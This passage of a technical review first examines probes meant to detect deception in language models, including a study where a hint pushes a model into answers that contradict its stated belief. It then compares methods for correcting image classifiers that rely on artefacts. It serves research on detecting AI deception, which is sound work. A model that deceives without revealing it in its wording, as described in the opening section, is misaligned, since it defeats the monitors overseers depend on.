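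Studies from 2026 mostly find that probes pick up surface features along with the intended concept, if they learn the concept at all. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) used probes to estimate foreign-language learners' proficiency from their writing. Performance fell by 37.9% on text collections that were not used in training. The paper attributes the drop to the probes having learned which languages and topics went with high scores.

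Probes meant to detect whether a language model is telling the truth have a similar history. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that early ones failed even on simple negation. For instance, a probe that had learned familiar word pairings could score "Paris is not in France" as true because "Paris" and "France" often appear together. The paper therefore gives more weight to results on new kinds of text than to those on text like the training data.

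*Position* (2026) tested existing deception probes on honest texts that had the surface features of deceptive ones, such as harmless sarcasm or a recited false statement. The probes often flagged these texts as deceptive. This directly tests whether the probes rely on surface features, because the texts keep those features without the intention to deceive. A probe can respond to both the features and the intention, so the test doesn't measure how well the probes detect real deception.

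Agreement between probes is weaker evidence. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) trained probes with differently worded prompts about deception, including evasion, forgery and white lies. Scores within one group of these probes correlated at 0.84 to 0.97, while control probes formed a separate group. The paper takes this as a sign that the deception probes detect something meaningful. They do seem to share something that the controls lack, but it could be a tone or a type of situation common to all the deception prompts.

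*Telling FIBS* (2026) tests whether probes can detect a language model's deception when the wording of its response doesn't reveal it. The researchers ask the model a multiple-choice question ten times and keep the question only if the model picks the same letter every time. They treat that letter as the model's belief. They then add a hint that pushes the model towards another letter, and count its answer as deceptive if it switches. They filter out responses that mention the answer key. Somebody who reads only the transcript can't tell whether the model believes what it wrote, so a probe that reacts only to deceptive-sounding language should fail. The paper concludes that probes can catch deception that a model does not put into words. That conclusion depends on whether an answer repeated ten times is a belief, and on whether the probe responds to the conflict with that belief or just to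 the hint.

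## Correcting a network when counterexamples are few

The biographies of nurses and professors contained no counterexamples, so only a person's knowledge of the task could correct the classifier. Many small collections contain a few, and several correction methods are designed to use them. Delzer and Bender compared five methods on image collections in which the rarest kinds of image appeared only eight times in the training data and twice in the validation data. Earlier evaluations often had hundreds of counterexamples for training and plenty for validation. Delzer and Bender deliberately kept the artefact in the validation data, because a developer with one small collection has no cleaner data.

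### Four groups in every collection

They used five collections:

| Collection | Task | Artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Squares | Is the small square dark or bright? | Brightness of the background |
| CelebA Smiling | Is the person smiling? | How opaque a watermark is |
| CelebA Blond | Is the person blond? | Gender |
| Camelyon17 | Does the tissue contain cancer? | Colour cast, which differs between two hospitals |
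| Follicles | Is the ovarian follicle at an early stage or growing? | Size of the follicle |

The squares are computer-generated, the CelebA images are photographs of celebrities, and the last two collections are microscope images. A follicle's stage depends on the layers of cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger.

Two classes and two values of the artefact make four groups. The first four collections come in two versions of 1,000 images each, with 800 for training and 200 for validation. In the *symmetric* version, the artefact matches the label in 98% of each class. For example, the smiling task has 490 serious faces with a faint watermark and 10 with a bold one, and 10 smiling faces with a faint watermark and 490 with a bold one. In the *asymmetric* version, one class has 250 images with each value of the artefact and the other has 490 and 10, so only one group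 is small. Delzer and Bender used the 1,507 follicle images as they were, with 117 in the smallest group.

The main measure is *average group accuracy*, the mean of the accuracies in the four groups. In a symmetric collection, a network that followed only the artefact would be right on 98% of the validation images but have an average group accuracy of 50%. The actual networks, ResNet-18s trained from scratch, came close to this. The one for the symmetric squares reached 97.5% accuracy in validation but an average group accuracy of 51.1% on a balanced test set. It classified every training image correctly, including the 16 counterexamples, so it memorised those 16 without learning to ignore the background.

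### How the five methods work

*Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) changes the loss that training minimises. Eight images out of 800 hardly affect the ordinary average loss, so Group DRO calculates the loss separately for each group and gives more weight to groups on which the network has done badly. When setting these weights, it also adds C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the number of images in the group and C is a constant. This term is seven times as large for a group of 8 as for a group of 392. The method needs a group label for every training and validation image. A network can still memorise eight images, which brings their loss close to zero, so Group DRO also uses a strong penalty on large parameters to make memorising harder.

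*Deep feature reweighting* (DFR) assumes that the earlier layers have learned the intended feature and that only the last layer gives the artefact too much weight. It retrains the last layer on a set with the same number of images from each group, so it needs group labels for enough images to build that set. The smallest group limits the size of this set, which here was 4 × 8 = 32 images. DFR works best with images the network has not seen, but Delzer and Bender took the 32 images from the training data so that no method had extra images. In most cases the network already classified all 32 correctly, so the loss was almost zero and retraining hardly changed anything.

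*P-ClArC* (projective class artifact compensation), from *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019), removes the artefact from the network's activations. It first finds the direction v that separates images with the artefact from images without it, much as a concept test does. It then replaces each activation a with

a′ = a − (v·a − v·z) v

Here v has length 1, and z is the average activation of images without the artefact. After this step, every image has the same value along v, so later layers can't use that direction to tell images apart.

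Suppose the activations behind the horse score, 1 × shape + 3 × tag, are (shape, tag), and z is an untagged horse, (1, 0). If v is exactly (0, 1), the correction changes a tagged car from (0, 1) to (0, 0), and its horse score falls from 3 to 0. A tagged horse changes from (1, 1) to (1, 0), and its score falls from 4 to 1, which is below the threshold of 2, so the later layers need some retraining. If v is inaccurate, say (0.6, 0.8), the tagged car becomes (−0.12, 0.84) and still scores 2.4, while the tagged horse becomes (0.52, 0.36) and scores only 1.6, so the network would classify the car as a horse and fail to recognize the actual horse.

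An accurate direction is hard to estimate when one group is small. The method that usually worked best here, which *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) also favours, amounts to subtracting the average activation without the artefact from the average with it, within one class. One of those averages then comes from only eight images. P-ClArC also alters every image, whether or not it contains the artefact. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) applies the projection only when the image meets a certain condition, but the comparison does not include this variant.

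*RR-ClArC*, from *From Hope to Safety* (2023), uses the same direction in a penalty. It resembles the "right for the right reasons" loss, but it penalises sensitivity to a direction in the activations instead of to marked pixels:

penalty = λ × (gradient of the score · v)²

The gradient of the horse score is (1, 3), so the penalty is 9λ when v = (0, 1). Training can reduce this penalty by lowering the weight of the tag. The penalty can also target a colour cast, because v need not correspond to a region of the image. But if v is inaccurate, the penalty also applies to the intended feature. For example, with v = (0.6, 0.8), a network that uses only the shape still has a penalty of 0.36λ. Both ClArC methods need artefact labels for a representative part of the collection.

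*Towards Fixing Clever-Hans Predictors with Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduces *counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD), which makes new counterexamples. A generator alters each image until the network classifies it differently, and a teacher who knows the task decides whether the class has really changed. For example, an untagged car has a horse score of 0. Painting a tag into the picture raises the score to 3, and the network classifies it as a horse. The teacher still sees a car, so the program adds the altered picture to the training data with the label "not a horse". If the generator had turned the car into a real horse, the teacher would have confirmed the new class, and the program would have discarded the picture. The network then trains on the enlarged collection.

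CFKD needs no group labels or prior knowledge of the artefact. Unlike the other four methods, it can also work when the artefact and the label always occur together. But it gives the teacher a lot of work. Delzer and Bender generated four altered images for each training and validation image, or 4,000 for a collection of 1,000, and used a network rather than a person as the teacher.

### Results with correct group labels

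In the first comparison, the four methods that need group labels had the correct ones. These are the average group accuracies on test images, in per cent:

| Collection | Uncorrected | CFKD | RR-ClArC | P-ClArC | Group DRO | DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 | 94.5 | 79.6 | 78.6 | 61.3 | 52.1 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 85.2 | 77.1 | 73.9 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 | 79.6 | 68.7 | 65.9 | 56.3 | 57.5 |
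| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 | 86.6 | 80.5 | 65.6 | 64.0 | 58.2 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 | 79.1 | 74.5 | 74.4 | 73.0 | 73.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 | 87.2 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 77.2 | 76.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 | 72.1 | 72.6 | 63.2 |
| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 | 75.4 | 75.1 | 81.5 | 81.0 | 81.8 |
| Follicles | 72.5 | 83.9 | 79.8 | 76.6 | 79.2 | 82.7 |

The three methods from explainability research, P-ClArC, RR-ClArC and CFKD, generally did better than DFR and Group DRO. The best result came from one of these three in eight of the nine rows. CFKD was the most consistent, ranking first in six rows and second in two. Averaged over the rows, accuracy rose from 64.7% to 68.8% with DFR, 71.3% with Group DRO, 75.2% with P-ClArC, 78.9% with RR-ClArC and 84.1% with CFKD.

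Most of this ranking comes from the squares and the faces. In the three rows with microscope images, the averages are 75.9% for DFR, 76.7% for P-ClArC, 77.6% for Group DRO, 78.7% for RR-ClArC and 79.3% for CFKD. All five methods improved on the uncorrected 67.7%, but the differences between them are small. DFR did well on the follicles, probably because it had 93 images per group instead of eight, and because the network had not memorised them.

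The follicle results are also imprecise. The reported accuracies for the weakest group are consistent with test groups of 24 and 27 images (70.8% is 17 out of 24, and 48.1% is 13 out of 27). One image in a group of that size changes the average group accuracy by about 1 point, which is roughly CFKD's lead over DFR on this dataset.

An average over groups can also hide a group that gets worse. On the asymmetric tissue images, CFKD's average stayed at 75.4%, but accuracy in the weakest group fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. Group DRO raised the weakest group's accuracy to 75.6%. Delzer and Bender looked at the altered tissue images and could not tell what had gone wrong, because judging them takes expert knowledge of tissue. On the asymmetric smiling collection, by contrast, CFKD raised accuracy in the weakest group from 1.0% to 84.4%.

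They trained only one network for each version of a collection. D'Amour et al. found that changing the random seed can alter which shortcut a network learns, so some of the smaller differences in the table might not appear again if the networks were retrained with a different seed.

### Group labels from heatmaps

Developers rarely have group labels, so for a second comparison Delzer and Bender obtained them with spectral relevance analysis, which groups images whose heatmaps look alike. The method worked well on the squares. In the symmetric version, it put 10 images in one small group and 11 in the other, and misplaced only two of the 21. On the symmetric smiling collection, it labeled 30 serious faces as having a bold watermark, but only 6 had one. The labels were not good enough to use for four of the nine collections, including both versions of the blond task.

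The result for the watermark is surprising, because the method became known for detecting a copyright tag. But a fifth of the horse photographs had that tag, whereas each small group here was one fiftieth of its class. Ten faces differ in many ways besides the watermark, so their heatmaps may have too little in common to be grouped together. The watermark was also present in every image and varied only in opacity.

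Standard clustering programs almost never produced usable groups, probably because the groups differed so much in size. After trying many settings, Delzer and Bender had to draw the boundaries by hand on a map of the heatmaps. They knew which artefact they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have produced the same labels.

Sometimes the analysis grouped the images by something else. A few tissue images from one hospital had a black bar across them, and all of those in the sample happened to show healthy tissue. The analysis separated these images instead of finding the colour cast. In the blond task, it often grouped the photographs by background colour. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because they had no labels to measure such artefacts, but a developer could find them useful.

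This table gives the average group accuracy with correct labels, followed by the result with labels from the heatmaps:

| Collection | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 52.1 → 52.1 | 61.3 → 64.2 | 78.6 → 76.1 | 79.6 → 86.8 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 73.9 → 68.8 | 77.1 → 76.8 | 85.2 → 76.2 | 92.4 → 90.4 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 57.5 → 54.0 | 56.3 → 59.6 | 65.9 → 64.6 | 68.7 → 57.0 |
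| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 81.8 → 77.5 | 81.0 → 77.0 | 81.5 → 76.5 | 75.1 → 75.8 |
| Follicles | 82.7 → 76.1 | 79.2 → 73.5 | 76.6 → 78.3 | 79.8 → 68.8 |

Most results got worse, as expected with wrong labels. RR-ClArC lost 11 points on the follicles and ended up below the uncorrected network's 72.5%. CFKD doesn't use group labels, so its results stayed the same and its lead grew.

Wrong labels can't explain all of the changes, though. The labels were almost perfect for both the symmetric and asymmetric squares, yet RR-ClArC's accuracy rose by 7 points on the symmetric squares and P-ClArC's fell by 9 points on the asymmetric ones.

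### Choosing a version with two counterexamples

The likely cause is how Delzer and Bender chose between versions of a corrected network. The ClArC methods have many settings, such as the layer in which to find the direction v. For RR-ClArC, the penalty weight λ alone ranged from 0.1 to 10 million. Delzer and Bender tried many combinations and kept the version with the highest average group accuracy in validation.

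With two validation images in a small group, the accuracy for that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Classifying one of them correctly raises the average group accuracy by 12.5 points, compared with about 0.26 points for one of the 98 images in a large group. The choice therefore depends mostly on two images in an asymmetric collection and four in a symmetric one.

If a developer tries enough versions of a network on four counterexamples, a poor version can easily get all four right by luck. A version that is right on 30% of counterexamples has a 0.8% chance (0.3⁴) of getting all four right. Among 100 such versions, the chance that at least one does so is 56% if their mistakes are independent. A good version that is right on 80% of counterexamples has only a 41% chance of getting all four right. Versions of the same network tend to make the same mistakes, so the real probabilities will differ,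 but trying more versions still makes a lucky result more likely.

Validation scores were misleading in several cases. The uncorrected network for the symmetric tissue images had an average group accuracy of 75% in validation but 55.3% in the test. With P-ClArC on the asymmetric blond collection, removing the artefact after the first layer scored best in validation, but removing it after the sixth worked best on the test images. RR-ClArC's drop to 57.0% on the smiling faces was also due to poor selection, because another of its 20 top-ranked versions would have done about as well as the best version with correct labels. Group DRO and DFR have few settings to choose from, which Delzer and Bender think helped make Group DRO's results more stable.

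Ten counterexamples for validation would not be enough either. Suppose one version gets 7 of them right and another gets 9. A network whose true accuracy on counterexamples is 80% gets 7 or fewer right about 32% of the time and 9 or more right about 38% of the time, so the two versions could easily be equally good. If their true accuracies were 70% and 90%, a standard significance test would need about 60 counterexamples per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing both versions on the same images could reduce this number. If 2% of a collection are counterexamples, getting 60 takes about 3,000 validation images.

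For some artefacts, a developer can make counterexamples by editing images. Changing the opacity of the watermark in all 200 validation photographs of faces would turn nearly all of them into counterexamples. Changing a person's gender or the size of a follicle without altering anything else is much harder.

CFKD uses a different criterion, *feedback accuracy*, which is the share of altered validation images in which the teacher agrees that the class has changed. With four altered images for each of 200 validation images, up to 800 judgements contribute to the score. The score's reliability depends on the generator. If the generator never alters a certain artefact, a network can rely on that artefact and still have a high feedback accuracy.

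### How independent the evidence for CFKD is

Sidney Bender, who developed CFKD with others, and Ole Delzer wrote the 2026 comparison in which CFKD came first. Both also worked on an earlier paper about the method, *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025), which reports CFKD results for the four symmetric collections and the follicles. All five figures are identical to those in the 2026 comparison, so the comparison adds results for the asymmetric versions but does not independently confirm the earlier ones.

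The figures for DFR differ between the two papers, although both appear to use the same collections. DFR's figure fell from 71.9% to 63.2% on the tissue images and rose from 73.3% to 82.7% on the follicles. These changes of about 9 points, reported by teams that share members, are larger than many of the differences between methods in the comparison.

CFKD also had an advantage in its teacher, a network trained on a version of each collection in which all four groups were equally large. A developer who had such a network would use it instead of correcting another one. Delzer and Bender use it as a substitute for a human expert, who should be able to recognise a smile or a tumour whatever the watermark or colour cast. The substitution is reasonable for smiles, but an expert who has to judge 4,000 altered tissue images will probably make more mistakes and take a long time. The other methods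 had perfect group labels in the first comparison, which is also unrealistic, so that comparison mainly shows what each method can do under favourable supervision.

Bender and colleagues tested a human teacher, but only on squares in which the artefact was less closely tied to the label. Feedback from the human improved the network, as did feedback from a program that knew where the small square was, but random answers reduced the network's accuracy to chance. The improvement therefore came from the teacher's judgements, not merely from the additional images. Another test supports this, since adding images altered by the same generative model, without targeting the network's weaknesses or asking a teacher, brought no improvement on three of the five collections.

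The choice of generator also mattered. CFKD reached 78.7% on the tissue images with a generator that Bender also helped to develop. With three other generators it reached between 48.4% and 55.3%, no better than the uncorrected network. Someone who uses the method with a different generator could therefore see no improvement.

CFKD improved accuracy less when the network was already more accurate before correction. Bender and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of UNI, a foundation model, using the same 1,000 tissue images. Its average group accuracy was 70.6% without correction, compared with 55.3% for the network trained from scratch. CFKD raised it to 75.2% and DFR to 73.6%. For a developer who can use a suitable foundation model, the choice between these methods may matter less than the main comparison suggests.

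Later papers have adopted CFKD, but they add little independent evidence. Bender also co-wrote *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (2026), which combines CFKD with a faster generator. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same generator. *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations* (2025) applies CFKD to datasets with classes of unequal size, again with networks as teachers. No unconnected group seems to have tested the complete method.

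Separate evidence supports its central idea of adding counterfactual images to the training data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) trained classifiers to detect fluid around the lungs in collections where the X-ray view correlated with the label. Adding counterfactual images made the classifiers rely less on the view without making them worse at the task. For comparison, repeated images and ordinary alterations were used to enlarge the collection by the same amount, so the difference was not due to its size. A different generator produced the test images, so a classifier could not do well just by learning the peculiarities of the generator used for training. These results support using counterfactual images to reduce reliance on a known artefact, but they don't show whether a teacher's feedback can correct reliance on an unknown one,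 which was not tested.

Delzer and Bender also measured only one artefact per collection, while real collections may contain several. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) warns that suppressing one shortcut can make a network rely more on another, and it provides test collections with multiple shortcuts. The black bar in the tissue images shows that the problem can arise even in a collection meant to have a single artefact. A correction that removed the colour cast could leave the bar as the easiest clue, and average group accuracy would not reveal this, because the four groups are defined without regard to the bar.

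### Removing the artefact from the images

Another option is to remove the artefact from the training images and train a new network. Schnake, Schöppenthau and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries*, do this with a *concept dictionary*, a large set of small image elements, such as strokes. For each image x, their method finds weights αⱼ for the elements dⱼ that make the following sum as small as possible:

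½ ‖Σⱼ αⱼdⱼ − x‖² + λ Σⱼ |αⱼ|

Like a sparse autoencoder, the method trades off accurate reconstruction against few active elements, but its elements are pieces of the image instead of directions inside a network. It keeps whatever the elements fail to reproduce as a remainder, so no information in the image is lost. It can then attribute the network's output to elements instead of pixels, and subtract unwanted elements from the image.

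Schnake and colleagues added a watermark to every 6 in a collection of handwritten digits, using a horizontal stripe, a dotted line whose position varied, or a small signature. They trained networks on these images, computed attributions for the dictionary elements, and removed the elements whose attributions overlapped most with the watermark. They then trained new networks on the cleaned images and tested them on images where the watermark appeared equally often on all digits. At best, the new networks came within 0.7 points of networks trained without the stripe, matched those trained without the dotted line, and came within 0.2 points of those trained without the signature.

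Removing dictionary elements left only a faint trace of the watermark. Removing the pixels that a heatmap marked worked less well, perhaps because the grey filling left visible edges that a new network could learn to use. The dictionary method cleans the image collection itself, so developers can use it for every network they train later.

The experiment made the task easier than it would be in practice. A mask gave the program the watermark's exact location, in place of a person who would recognise it. Accuracy also depends on how many elements the program removes. Schnake and colleagues tried a range of numbers and report the highest test accuracy, but a developer without counterexamples has no such test for choosing the number.

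A dictionary learned from few images can also overfit them. Schnake and colleagues suggest instead using elements defined by a formula, such as striped patterns of various sizes and angles. These need no training images but describe the digits less efficiently. About 10,000 of them reproduced the digits with almost twice the error of 800 learned elements.
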